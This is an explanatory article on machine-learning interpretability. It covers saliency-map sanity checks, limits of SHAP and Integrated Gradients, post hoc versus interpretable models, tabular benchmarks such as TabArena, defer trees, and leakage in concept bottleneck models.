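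Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the first way and suggest the second as an approximation that is easier to compute. But the second runs the model on unrealistic people, such as 18-year-olds with 20 prior offences. A user who sees a SHAP score for race needs to know which version the software used. Researchers have also built models that treat groups unfairly in ways that explanations like these don't reveal.

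### Do heat maps depend on what a network has learned?

LIME and SHAP can explain a model using only its inputs and outputs. Heat maps for image classifiers, also called saliency maps, colour the pixels that supposedly mattered most. They mostly come from methods that use the network's internal values, so one might expect them to reflect the network closely.

The simplest map shows the gradient, which is how much a very slight change in each pixel would change the score for a label. The program computes it by working backwards through the network's layers. A variant called Guided Backprop drops negative values along the way, which makes the picture cleaner. GradCAM uses one of the network's last layers to mark larger regions. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients on a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images.

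Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. Everything a network learns is in its weights, so if they are replaced with random numbers, the network can no longer recognise anything, and a map of what it had learned should change completely. The researchers randomised a well-known photo classifier in 17 steps, starting at the output and ending with every layer random, and compared the map at each step with the original. They repeated this with smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

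In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise its training images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The gradient and GradCAM passed. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backprop with GradCAM, failed because their maps stayed nearly the same no matter how many layers were random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the label "bird", so a viewer would probably not notice the problem.

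In the Integrated Gradients maps, the bird stayed visible after several steps of scrambling, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, became unrelated to the original signs almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues attributed the visible outline to the method's multiplication by the image. When they multiplied an image by random numbers, its outline also stayed visible.

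*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* reran these tests in 2021 and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to scrambling. This fits the failure of Guided Backprop, which modifies them.

### Criticism of the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, later questioned what a failure means. They pointed out that the test images usually show one object in the middle, so a trained and an untrained network may both respond mainly to that object. Even a perfect method would then draw similar maps for both networks.

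Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the maps for a trained and an untrained network ought to differ. In one, each image combined two photos, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photos for an untrained one. So on this task its maps did depend on the network, and they were also correct. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a method whose output is independent of the model is no use for explaining it. But they object that, with well-chosen tasks, the test may be so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from bad ones.

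Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further faults, one of them in the measurement. Maps do better on the test the more they change, and pure noise changes more than anything else. They proved that random maps get nearly the best possible result on SSIM, one of the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. Gradient maps are noisy, which may be part of the reason they did well.

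The other fault is that scrambling from the output backwards leaves the early layers unchanged. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, later layers cannot either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the scrambling. This argument applies less when every layer is random, and the Guided Backprop maps of Adebayo and colleagues hardly changed even then.

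Binder and colleagues also compared the methods on a different test, which blurs parts of the image and checks whether the prediction changes most when the parts the map marks as most important are blurred. Guided Backprop did substantially better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients, reversing the 2018 order. It is therefore unsafe to choose or reject a method on the scrambling test alone.

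Researchers now use the test more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports results with all the main layers scrambled and leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as one diagnostic among several. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods, still requires an explanation method to pass both 2018 tests, but adds that a method can pass them and be uninformative for the task.

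Rudin's more basic objection to heat maps is that they can correctly show which part of an image a network uses without showing how the network uses it. No scrambling test addresses this. She shows two maps for a photo of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

### What attribution scores cannot tell you

Even when an attribution does depend on the model, users often want to conclude more from it, for instance that raising a feature with a positive score would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores do not in general support such conclusions.

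For example, two banks might each use income alone to predict whether to approve a loan. Both models give an applicant a 50% chance of approval and give all applicants 30% on average, so SHAP gives her income a score of +20 points in both. But around her income, the predicted chance rises with income at the first bank and falls at the second. The score compares her with the average applicant, whose income may be far from hers, so it doesn't show how her chance would change if she earned slightly more.

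The theorem covers any attribution method that meets two conditions. It must be complete, which means that the scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. It must also be linear, which here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. The proof makes two assumptions about the model and the data:

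- The input can take a range of values around the applicant's, and some of the comparison cases lie outside the neighbourhood she is asking about. One training example outside it is enough.
- The family of possible models is flexible enough to behave in any given way near the applicant and to be adjusted freely farther away. Neural networks of reasonable size are.

Given these, take any two ways a model might behave near the applicant, such as rising and falling. The proof constructs a model of each kind with the same score. Let sensitivity be the chance that a user who sees only the score detects the first behaviour when it is there, and specificity the chance that she rules it out when the model has the second. Taking the worst case over all the models, the theorem says

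sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss also reaches 1, so the score guarantees nothing better than guessing.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero as evidence that a rule for admitting patients had no effect on survival. But by the theorem, a Shapley value of zero does not show that changing the feature would leave the output unchanged.

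A worst case may be rare, so they also ran experiments on five tables of data and three sets of images. They trained ten networks on each and used explanation methods to predict which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. They found the true answers by changing the inputs and rerunning the networks. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

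Despite the theorem, most attribution methods describe linear models correctly, and the gradient is reliable for a sufficiently small change. Anyone who can run the model can also answer a specific question by trying many altered inputs. For example, if the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in ten pixels can move the output by more than 1%. This test gives no false alarms and finds over 90% of real effects. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this method works best for narrow questions.

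*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, and the computer program Lean has checked the proof. When features are strongly correlated, like the overlapping counts of hospital stays in the readmission data, equally accurate models can differ in which feature matters more. A ranking that places one feature above the other and is faithful to each model must then change between models, so no ranking can be faithful, complete and stable at once.

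This applies to readable models too, so it does not favour them over post hoc explanations. Stability is the property to give up when someone wants to know about one particular model, because the explanation should change when another model replaces it. Instability is a more serious problem for a regulator or scientist who wants to know which feature matters in general.

### The case for post hoc explanations

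Defenders of post hoc methods can accept most of this and argue, more modestly, that a method can expose a particular fault in a model without revealing everything about it, and that users can check how well the method works. Ribeiro and colleagues trained readable models that used at most ten words for any product review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found over 90% of those words. It can also report how closely its formula fits the altered copies, so users can tell when the fit is poor.

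Rudin argues that a high rate of agreement between explanations and the model isn't enough, because if a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody knows which, a user can't trust any of them. An explanation that fits the model's outputs well may also give the wrong reasons for them. For example, it may attribute a score to race when the model used criminal history, because the two vary together in court records. Someone who can run the model can reduce the second problem by changing race and leaving everything else alone. If the model ignores race, its output will stay the same, so the test gives causal evidence about the model. ProPublica could not run this test on COMPAS, so much of the trouble there came from secrecy rather than from post hoc explanation as such.

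Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. Some of this change may come from looking at the photos twice, because the study had no comparison group that saw them twice without explanations.

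In another experiment with the newsgroup posts, the original classifier was right on 94.0% of held-out posts, and a version trained without many of the misleading words was right on 88.6%. On a separate collection of web pages, the original was right on 57.3% and the cleaned version on 69.0%. Choosing by accuracy on the held-out posts would therefore have led to the worse classifier. Crowd workers who saw explanations were good at picking the better one. Other crowd workers, with no training in machine learning, then marked words to delete from the original. After three rounds of under four minutes each, the retrained classifiers did better on the web pages.

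In that case, explanations made the final model more accurate. Post hoc methods do take computing time. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for an image network.

Rudin grants that post hoc methods can catch some faults. One X-ray classifier had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on images from mobile machines, and she writes that an explanation method would have revealed this just as surely as an interpretable model would. Her objection is strongest when an explanation has to justify a decision about a particular person, because that person needs the actual reason, not just a useful hint.

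The disagreement continues, especially in medicine. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) responds to critics who say that post hoc explanations give doctors a false sense of understanding and do not help them judge when to rely on a model. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the world, and uses this distinction to defend post hoc methods as tools for scientific discovery. Scientists can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it by experiment, which a defendant waiting for a bail decision usually cannot do.

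## A credit-scoring contest and later accuracy comparisons on tables of data

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the credit scores that most American lenders use, held a contest to predict which borrowers would fall seriously behind on payments. It supplied records of about 10,000 people who had applied for credit secured on their homes, with 23 facts about each from their credit reports. According to *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (INFORMS, 2026), a report of Rudin's keynote lecture to that society of operations researchers, the organisers asked for a black box and an explanation of it because they assumed that no interpretable model would be as accurate.

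Rudin's team at Duke University entered an interpretable model instead. It sorts the 23 inputs into ten groups, such as late payments or recent applications for credit. For each group, a small logistic regression turns the inputs into a risk between 0 and 1. A second layer gives each risk a fixed weight, adds them up and converts the total into the applicant's overall risk. A loan officer can see which group raised the risk most and which facts within that group were responsible. The team found that this model was as accurate as the black boxes, and so were scoring systems short enough to fit on one slide. FICO gave the entry a special award.

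Later results on what appear to be the same data show that a black box could have gained little. In *TabArena*, a public benchmark for tables of data, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) report an AUC of 0.786 for logistic regression and 0.799 for an explainable boosting machine (EBM), the kind of additive model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. The best boosted trees also reached 0.799, and a pretrained neural network reached 0.801. Each figure varied by about 0.005 between splits of the data, so the EBM did about as well as the black boxes.

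### Why a simple model may be among the best

Rudin explains such results with an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, that the same data often support many models that predict about equally well but look nothing alike. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set is the collection of models that come close to the best one. For a family of models F, it is

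R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and ε is the extra error the user will tolerate, say one percentage point.

The large families of models that black boxes come from also contain simple models. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that every scoring system is a linear model and every linear model is an additive model. Boosted trees can closely imitate additive models. If the Rashomon set takes up a large share of F, and simple models are scattered throughout F, then the set probably includes a simple model, which would perform at most ε worse than the best model in F.

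Noise makes the set larger. Noise here means that people with identical inputs can have different outcomes, as when one of two similar borrowers loses her job. Suppose that a fraction ρ of outcomes, chosen at random, goes the opposite way from what the inputs suggest. A model that would be wrong in a fraction e of cases without noise is then wrong in

ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × e

of them. Without noise, a complex model might make 2% errors and a simple one 8%, a gap of 6 points. If 30% of outcomes flip, their error rates become 30.8% and 33.2%, and the gap shrinks to 2.4 points. A user who tolerates 3 points of extra error would reject the simple model in the first case and accept it in the second.

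Noise also makes complex models harder to train, because they can more easily fit chance patterns in the training data and then do worse on new cases. When practitioners notice this, they switch to simpler models. Rudin argues that making a model interpretable therefore does not reduce its accuracy in lending, health care and criminal justice, where nobody can predict outcomes perfectly. The FICO data fit this account, since even the best models, with an AUC of 0.80, rank one in five pairs of good and bad borrowers the wrong way round. Every method was also wrong about a third of the time on the problem where the three rules matched COMPAS.

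A large Rashomon set also lets people choose a model for reasons other than accuracy. Most training programs return a single model, and a user who dislikes it has to change settings and retrain. Rudin's group has built software that lists all the decision trees that perform almost as well as the best one, so users can keep only those that meet a condition, such as never lowering the predicted risk when late payments rise.

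### When the argument fails

A large Rashomon set may not contain a simple model. Suppose a machine fails when exactly one of its two valves is open. Many models can represent this rule perfectly, but all of them must consider the valves together. A model that adds a separate score for each valve will get at least one of the four combinations wrong. Even when a simple model exists, it may be hard to find. Searching for the best small decision tree can take impractically long when there are many inputs, and Rudin thinks earlier researchers underrated such trees because their search methods were poor.

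The noise argument doesn't apply where outcomes follow closely from the inputs, as in many physical measurements. Noise also depends on which inputs are available. If a lender starts collecting detailed records of its customers' spending, repayment may become more predictable, and a complex model could gain an advantage it lacked on credit reports. Rudin's claim about lending is therefore about the data lenders use now.

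The size of ε also matters. For a lender that decides a million applications a year, a loss of half a percentage point in accuracy means 5,000 more mistakes. A small average loss can also fall mostly on one group. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of training additive models and found that equally accurate ones could contradict each other. Models that used only a few inputs sometimes missed patterns and treated rare groups unfairly. The simplest model in the set may therefore be a poor choice for people who are unlike most others in the data.

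### Comparisons across many datasets

The FICO data are one case, and researchers have since compared models on many datasets. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tables of data. They used 68,500 runs to search widely for good settings for every model, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. This is weaker than saying interpretable models perform as well as black boxes, because a black box could be slightly better on most of the datasets without the trade-off being strict.

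*The Non-linear Nature of the Cost of Comprehensibility* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2022), an earlier study from the University of Antwerp and the business school INSEAD, found roughly this pattern across 90 classification datasets. Black boxes were more accurate than comprehensible models on 69% of the datasets, usually by a small margin and by a very large one on only a few. The size of the margin depended partly on how noisy the data were and how complex a model they required, as one would expect from the Rashomon argument.

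In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study on 216 datasets, with more than 700,000 training runs. They count sixteen interpretable methods, nine for predicting numbers and seven for predicting categories, though four appear in both lists. None of the sixteen is a black box, so the study cannot show how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable method.

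The comparison by Billa and colleagues shows that the choice among interpretable models matters. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were consistently best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best at predicting categories, and the characteristics of a dataset were little help in choosing one. Methods that search for the smallest adequate model also took much longer to train, and the researchers call this extra time an "interpretability tax".

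### TabArena

The benchmark that includes the FICO data gives the clearest evidence that explainability can reduce accuracy. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept only 51, mainly because the others were duplicates, did not come from tables or did not represent a real prediction problem. Each of the 51 has 500 to 250,000 training cases. The benchmark tests most methods with their default settings and 200 random alternatives, and also scores a weighted average of each method's best versions.

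TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating system that comes from chess. Each dataset is a match between every two methods, and the method with the lower error wins. The expected chance that method A beats method B is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A lead of 400 Elo points means winning about 91% of the time. Elo ignores the size of a win, so a method that always wins by a tiny margin gets a high rating. The benchmark therefore also reports how much lower the best method's error was than each method's, averaged over the datasets.

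*TabAbax*, a report by Cheng, Gao and colleagues (31 October 2026), gives the full standings of 99 entries. The table shows some of them. The chances of beating the EBM are calculated from the formula. The linear models, EBM and boosted trees are the tuned and averaged versions.

| Method | Can people read it? | Elo | Chance of beating the EBM | How much lower the best method's error was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
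| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | No | 1,957 | 98% | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | No | 1,859 | 97% | 7.6% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | No | 1,411 | 71% | 17.1% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | No | 1,400 | 70% | 16.7% |
| EBM | Yes | 1,254 | – | 20.6% |
| Linear models | Yes | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

The EBM ranks 58th. Boosted trees beat it on about seven datasets in ten, and the best pretrained models beat it on nearly all. The differences in error are smaller. The last column implies that the EBM's error is roughly 4% larger than LightGBM's and 20% larger than Kumo-Tabular's. For yes-or-no predictions, TabArena defines error as 1 minus the AUC. Where LightGBM had an AUC of 0.80, the EBM would therefore have about 0.79, and where Kumo-Tabular had 0.80, the EBM would have about 0.76.

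These conversions are rough because a few datasets with large gaps pull up the averages. Erickson and colleagues' 2025 results for individual datasets show how uneven the gaps are. In the selection below, the first four rows give the AUC (higher is better) and the last two give the typical error (lower is better).

| Dataset | Linear model | EBM | Best boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on credit cards | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 |
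| Diabetes | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| Access rights of Amazon employees | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.883 |
| Satisfaction of airline passengers | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section (decibels) | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.33 |
| Price of diamonds (dollars) | 1,144 | 612 | 519 |

On credit cards and diabetes, where outcomes are noisy, the EBM did as well as boosted trees. It did clearly worse on wing noise, a laboratory measurement with little randomness. On airline satisfaction, it ranked nearly three times as many pairs wrongly as boosted trees did, although all the scores were high. The pattern supports Rudin's explanation, though not perfectly. The Amazon data are also noisy, but CatBoost beat the EBM on them by 0.041, and even the linear model did better than the EBM.

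TabArena's comparison favors EBMs in two ways. Their training sometimes ran past the one-hour limit that applied to other methods, and the averaged version combines several EBMs, which makes it harder to interpret than a single one. With tuning but no averaging, the EBM's rating falls to 1,220. In the 2025 results, tuning an EBM took about 1,330 seconds per thousand rows of data, against about 420 for LightGBM. With default settings, both took under five seconds.

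### What pretrained models add

The methods at the top of the table are pretrained tabular models, which did not exist when Rudin wrote her 2018 paper. A pretrained tabular model is a large neural network trained on many tables, most of them artificial. A program typically creates an artificial table by drawing a random network of causes and effects and generating data from it. Ordinary methods train a new model on each dataset, but a pretrained model takes all the labelled rows of a user's table as input and predicts the missing labels in new rows without further training.

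The general-purpose network's predictions are especially hard to explain. There is no separate model of loan repayment to inspect, since each prediction depends on the network and on every past borrower in the table.

Several companies are competing for first place, and which model leads depends on who publishes the ranking. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by that model's makers, ranks TabPFN-3.5-Thinking first, but the standings that Cheng and colleagues printed don't include that version. No interpretable model is near the top of either list.

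The pretrained models' lead may be smaller in practice than on TabArena, which tests every method on randomly chosen rows. A bank has to predict how next year's applicants will behave, and a hospital may buy a model trained on other hospitals' patients. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets that includes such cases. The three pretrained models it tested led on small datasets and on randomly chosen rows. But they lost to boosted trees and conventional neural networks when the test rows came from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital, or when the table had more than 100,000 rows.

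Newer pretrained models have since taken the top places on BeyondArena's classification datasets as a whole. BeyondArena does not test EBMs, so its results do not show whether EBMs lose more or less accuracy than black boxes when conditions change.

### How simple does a readable model have to be?

All these comparisons count an EBM as readable, although the tests with data scientists showed that people have trouble with its plots. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that an EBM's surfaces for pairs of inputs are often too irregular for an expert to check against what is known in the field. His alternative uses at most fifteen surfaces, each with only one smooth hill or valley. In a model of who survived the *Titanic*, for example, one hill shows that women in the upper class were more likely to survive.

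On the bicycle rental data, the typical error was about 100 rentals for an additive model without pairs, 66 for Koike's model and 49 for an EBM with pairs, so a few simple surfaces recovered much of the accuracy that the plain additive model lost. Koike's model compared less favourably on a diabetes dataset and an income dataset, where its AUCs were 0.824 and 0.912, against 0.831 and 0.929 for the EBM and 0.825 and 0.907 for logistic regression. The accuracy lost to interpretability therefore depends on how strictly one defines a readable model, and a comparison that uses EBMs underestimates the loss for anyone who needs a simpler model.

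### Sending hard cases to a black box

In 2026, researchers who accept that a gap exists on some data made two proposals for narrowing it. In one, *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, write that single well-optimised trees can match black boxes mainly when the data are noisy, and that a gap remains elsewhere. Their method uses small decision trees for most cases and passes the rest to a black box.

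Each leaf, or endpoint, of a defer tree either makes a prediction or defers. The program looks for a tree that minimises

τ × (number of leaves − 1) + Σ wᵢ × (errorᵢ + η × deferᵢ)

The sum runs over the training cases. For case i, errorᵢ is 1 if the final prediction is wrong, deferᵢ is 1 if the tree passes the case on, and wᵢ is its weight. The constant τ is the penalty for each extra leaf, and η is the penalty for deferring.

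Suppose that η is 0.1 and that 100 applicants, each with a weight of 1, reach the same leaf. If the tree predicts for them, it makes 30 mistakes, for a loss of 30. If the black box would make 15 mistakes, deferring to it gives a loss of 25 (15 for the mistakes and 10 for the deferrals), so the leaf defers. If the black box would make 22 mistakes, deferring gives a loss of 32, so the tree makes the predictions. In general, a leaf defers only when the black box's error rate is lower than the tree's by more than η.

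A single tree may still defer many cases, so the method builds a sequence:

1. It trains a black box on all the data.
2. It fits a small tree that can defer to the black box.
3. It gives full weight to the deferred cases and less weight to the others, depending on how far they are from the region where the tree defers.
4. It trains a new black box and a new tree with these weights, and places the new tree after the last one.

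The program repeats the last two steps until no cases are left to defer, the number of deferred cases stops falling or the sequence reaches its maximum length. A black box can look very accurate on training cases it has memorised, and a tree would then defer cases where the black box is unreliable. The weights in step 3 make this less likely by keeping some of the nearby cases in the training data.

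In a model of the bicycle data, two trees with a total of 13 leaves are used to predict most cases, and the rest, which reach three leaves of the second tree, go to boosted trees. Heile and colleagues report that such sequences can be as accurate as large collections of trees while using only one or a few small trees for most cases.

Deferral is a problem for a bank because the deferred applicants are those whom simple rules judge inaccurately, and some of them will have good reason to dispute a refusal. A borrower whom the first tree refuses can read the rule that applied to her, but a deferred borrower gets only a post hoc explanation. The bank could make every decision readable by using an EBM as the final model instead of a black box, but it might lose some accuracy on the hard cases.

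### Learning interactions from a pretrained model

The other proposal keeps the whole model readable and uses a black box only while building it. An EBM normally chooses combinations of inputs by quickly searching through pairs. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead take the combinations from TabPFN, a pretrained tabular model. Their method, TabDistill, gives the dataset to TabPFN, then hides various sets of inputs in each row and records how the prediction changes. This shows which inputs TabPFN uses in combination. TabDistill counts how often each combination appears and passes the most frequent ones to an EBM, which learns their effects from the original data.

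This avoids Rudin's objection to substitute models, because the EBM makes the predictions itself. Its terms explain those predictions faithfully even if TabDistill's analysis of TabPFN was wrong. Errors in that analysis would lower the EBM's accuracy, which ordinary testing can detect.

Jia and colleagues tested TabDistill on 79 small datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten inputs. They ranked nine ways of choosing one to eight combinations of inputs, with 1 as the best rank. For predicting numbers, TabDistill had an average rank of 3.5, compared with 4.6 for the usual search. For predicting categories, the average ranks were 3.1 and 3.8. Ranks do not show how much the error fell, and datasets this small leave little room for complicated patterns. TabDistill can also pick combinations of three inputs, which a single heat map cannot display.

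They also ranked an EBM with four of these combinations against five other models on datasets where the task was to predict a number. The EBM had an average rank of 2.3, better than the 3.3 of XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. TabPFN, which had supplied the combinations, did better than both, with an average rank of 1.6.

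## Bird and X-ray classifiers that reason through named concepts

Additive models and rule lists need inputs that mean something to people, such as age or late payments. An image classifier takes in pixels, and a curve showing how one pixel's brightness affects a diagnosis would be useless to a doctor. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) returned to an older solution to this problem. Its networks first score an image on a list of concepts that people have named, then compute the answer from those scores alone. The layer that holds the scores is called the concept bottleneck, and the language model Steerling-8B later used a similar layer.

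Koh and colleagues built such networks for two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 on 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was to sort 11,788 photographs of birds into 200 species, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as whether the wings are black.

### Two losses and three ways to train

The network has two parts. The first, g, turns the image x into concept scores, and the second, f, turns the scores into a label. Training requires images for which people have supplied both the true concepts c and the true label y. It tries to reduce two losses:

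concept loss = Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

label loss = L_Y(f(g(x)), y)

L_C measures how far the score for concept j is from the value people gave it, and L_Y measures how far the final answer is from the right one. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict the label from the true concepts. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
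- **Sequential:** g learns first. Then f learns from g's scores, so it can adapt to g's mistakes.
- **Joint:** both parts learn at once, by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. A large λ keeps the scores close to the named concepts. With λ at zero, nothing ties them to the concepts, and the result is an ordinary network.

The table compares these models with ordinary networks on images held back from training.

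| Model | Knees: typical error (grades) | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also predicts the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

Koh and colleagues call the bottleneck models comparable to the ordinary network, which is fair for the knees, where the bottlenecks were slightly better. But the bottlenecks had extra information from the concept labels, and the last row shows that this information also helps an ordinary network whose answer does not pass through the concepts. Compared with that network, the bottleneck has almost no advantage on knees, and its error rate on birds is 3.7 percentage points higher.

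The knee task also suits a bottleneck unusually well. Radiologists use these same concepts to decide the grade, so the ten scores contain most of the information needed to predict it. The sequential model matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the training images, although radiologists had to label the concepts in each one.

The bottleneck also reduced errors when the birds' backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then switched the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misclassified 48.2%. A concept such as black wings belongs to many species and so appears against many backgrounds, which makes it harder for the network to confuse the concept with a background.

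Koh and colleagues tested whether the same concepts could be recovered from an ordinary network after training. They used a linear formula to predict each concept from the network's internal values. On birds, the formulas were wrong about 9% of the time, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Even with an accurate formula, a user would not know how to change one concept inside the network without changing the others.

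### Correcting one concept

Suppose that f calculates the arthritis grade as

0.2 + 0.5 × bone spurs + 0.7 × joint narrowing

In an example with invented numbers, the network scores an X-ray 2 for bone spurs and 1 for narrowing, so the grade is 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.7 = 1.9. A doctor sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes its score to 0. The program reruns f, and the grade falls to 0.9. This also gives the doctor a counterfactual explanation, that without the spur the model would have graded the knee about 1 instead of 2.

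As with the pneumonia curves, this is a causal claim about the model, not the patient. Koh and colleagues note that if swelling often accompanies arthritis, correcting a wrong swelling score can improve the model's prediction, but reducing the patient's swelling may have no effect on the arthritis.

In the experiments, a program rather than a doctor corrected the predicted concepts, using the values in the dataset. It started with the concepts whose correction had helped most on other X-rays. Correcting two of the ten reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Without corrections, the independent model was slightly worse than the others, but it was the best once all ten concepts were correct, because its second part had learned from true concepts.

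In the real knee models, f was a small three-layer neural network. Corrections helped less when Koh and colleagues replaced it with a single linear layer, which is easier to read, and the researchers could not explain why.

Corrections also improved the bird models, but a large improvement required correcting several groups of concepts, each covering a feature such as wing colour. These results are optimistic. The crowd workers' original labels were unreliable, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird the concepts that most photographs of its species had. A "corrected" concept is therefore a fact about the species, and enough of these facts nearly identify the species. A real user would also misjudge some concepts.

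One knee model got slightly worse when the program corrected its concepts. Training had put little weight (λ = 0.01) on matching the model's scores to the concepts.

### Leakage

The usual explanation for such failures is leakage, meaning that concept scores carry information their names do not describe. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, gives the example of a classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts cannot be used to distinguish them. After joint training, however, g can score fur slightly above tail for cats, say 0.91 and 0.89, and the reverse for dogs. The second part of the network then identifies the animal by comparing the two scores.

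This damages both faithfulness and intelligibility. A reader who sees "fur: 0.91" will think the animal almost certainly has fur, but the network is using the number as a sign of a cat. The scores are still the entire input to the final step, just as the rows of the pneumonia model were its entire calculation, but their names no longer describe what they contribute. The reader also can't predict the effect of a change. Raising fur from 0.91 to 1 may turn a right answer into a wrong one, because it erases the hidden signal.

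Concept scores can carry extra information even without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a sequential model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Its only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and the researchers removed all fours and fives from the data. Both concepts were false for every image, so a model that used only their true values would be right half the time, but this model was right 69% of the time. A score for "four" reflects how much an image resembles a four, which gives information about its shape even when the digit is a seven.

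In the bird data, Havasi and colleagues found that a joint model with λ at 0.01 named the right species in 82.1% of photographs but got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1% of them. Koh and colleagues had reported an average error of 3% per concept for a joint model with the same λ, which amounts to three or four wrong concepts per bird. When Havasi and colleagues gave the jointly trained models the true value of every concept, the models still made mistakes.

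Leakage can therefore make a model look better on an ordinary accuracy test. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the maximum achievable from the true concepts. Surprisingly high accuracy from a bottleneck model with a poor list of concepts is a reason to suspect leakage.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to pass only yes or no to the second part, so that 0.91 and 0.89 both become 1. Researchers call these values hard concepts and the original scores soft concepts. In a test with deliberately uninformative concepts, reported in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), soft concepts gave high accuracy, while hard ones lowered it to about 50%, as uninformative concepts should.

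On birds, the hard model of Havasi and colleagues was right 79.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for the best soft model. Part of this loss came from predicting each concept separately, which can produce impossible combinations such as fur and scales. Havasi and colleagues therefore predicted the concepts one after another, basing each prediction on the earlier ones. Accuracy rose to 81.7%, and the model got all 112 concepts right in 81.4% of photographs. By the researchers' rough figures, this model took more than four and a half hours to train, compared with about two hours for the plain hard model and less than one for the soft models.

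Hard concepts can still leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined at random, could together carry a good deal of information about an image.

They also cannot help when the list of concepts is incomplete. If two species differ only in the shape of the tail and no concept describes tails, a bottleneck that uses only the named concepts cannot distinguish them. A side channel solves this by giving the second part extra, unnamed information from the image. Koh and colleagues considered this idea but noted that a user who corrects "black wings" cannot be sure that the correction takes full effect, because the side channel may carry its own information about the wings. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) likewise treat side channels as a source of leakage.

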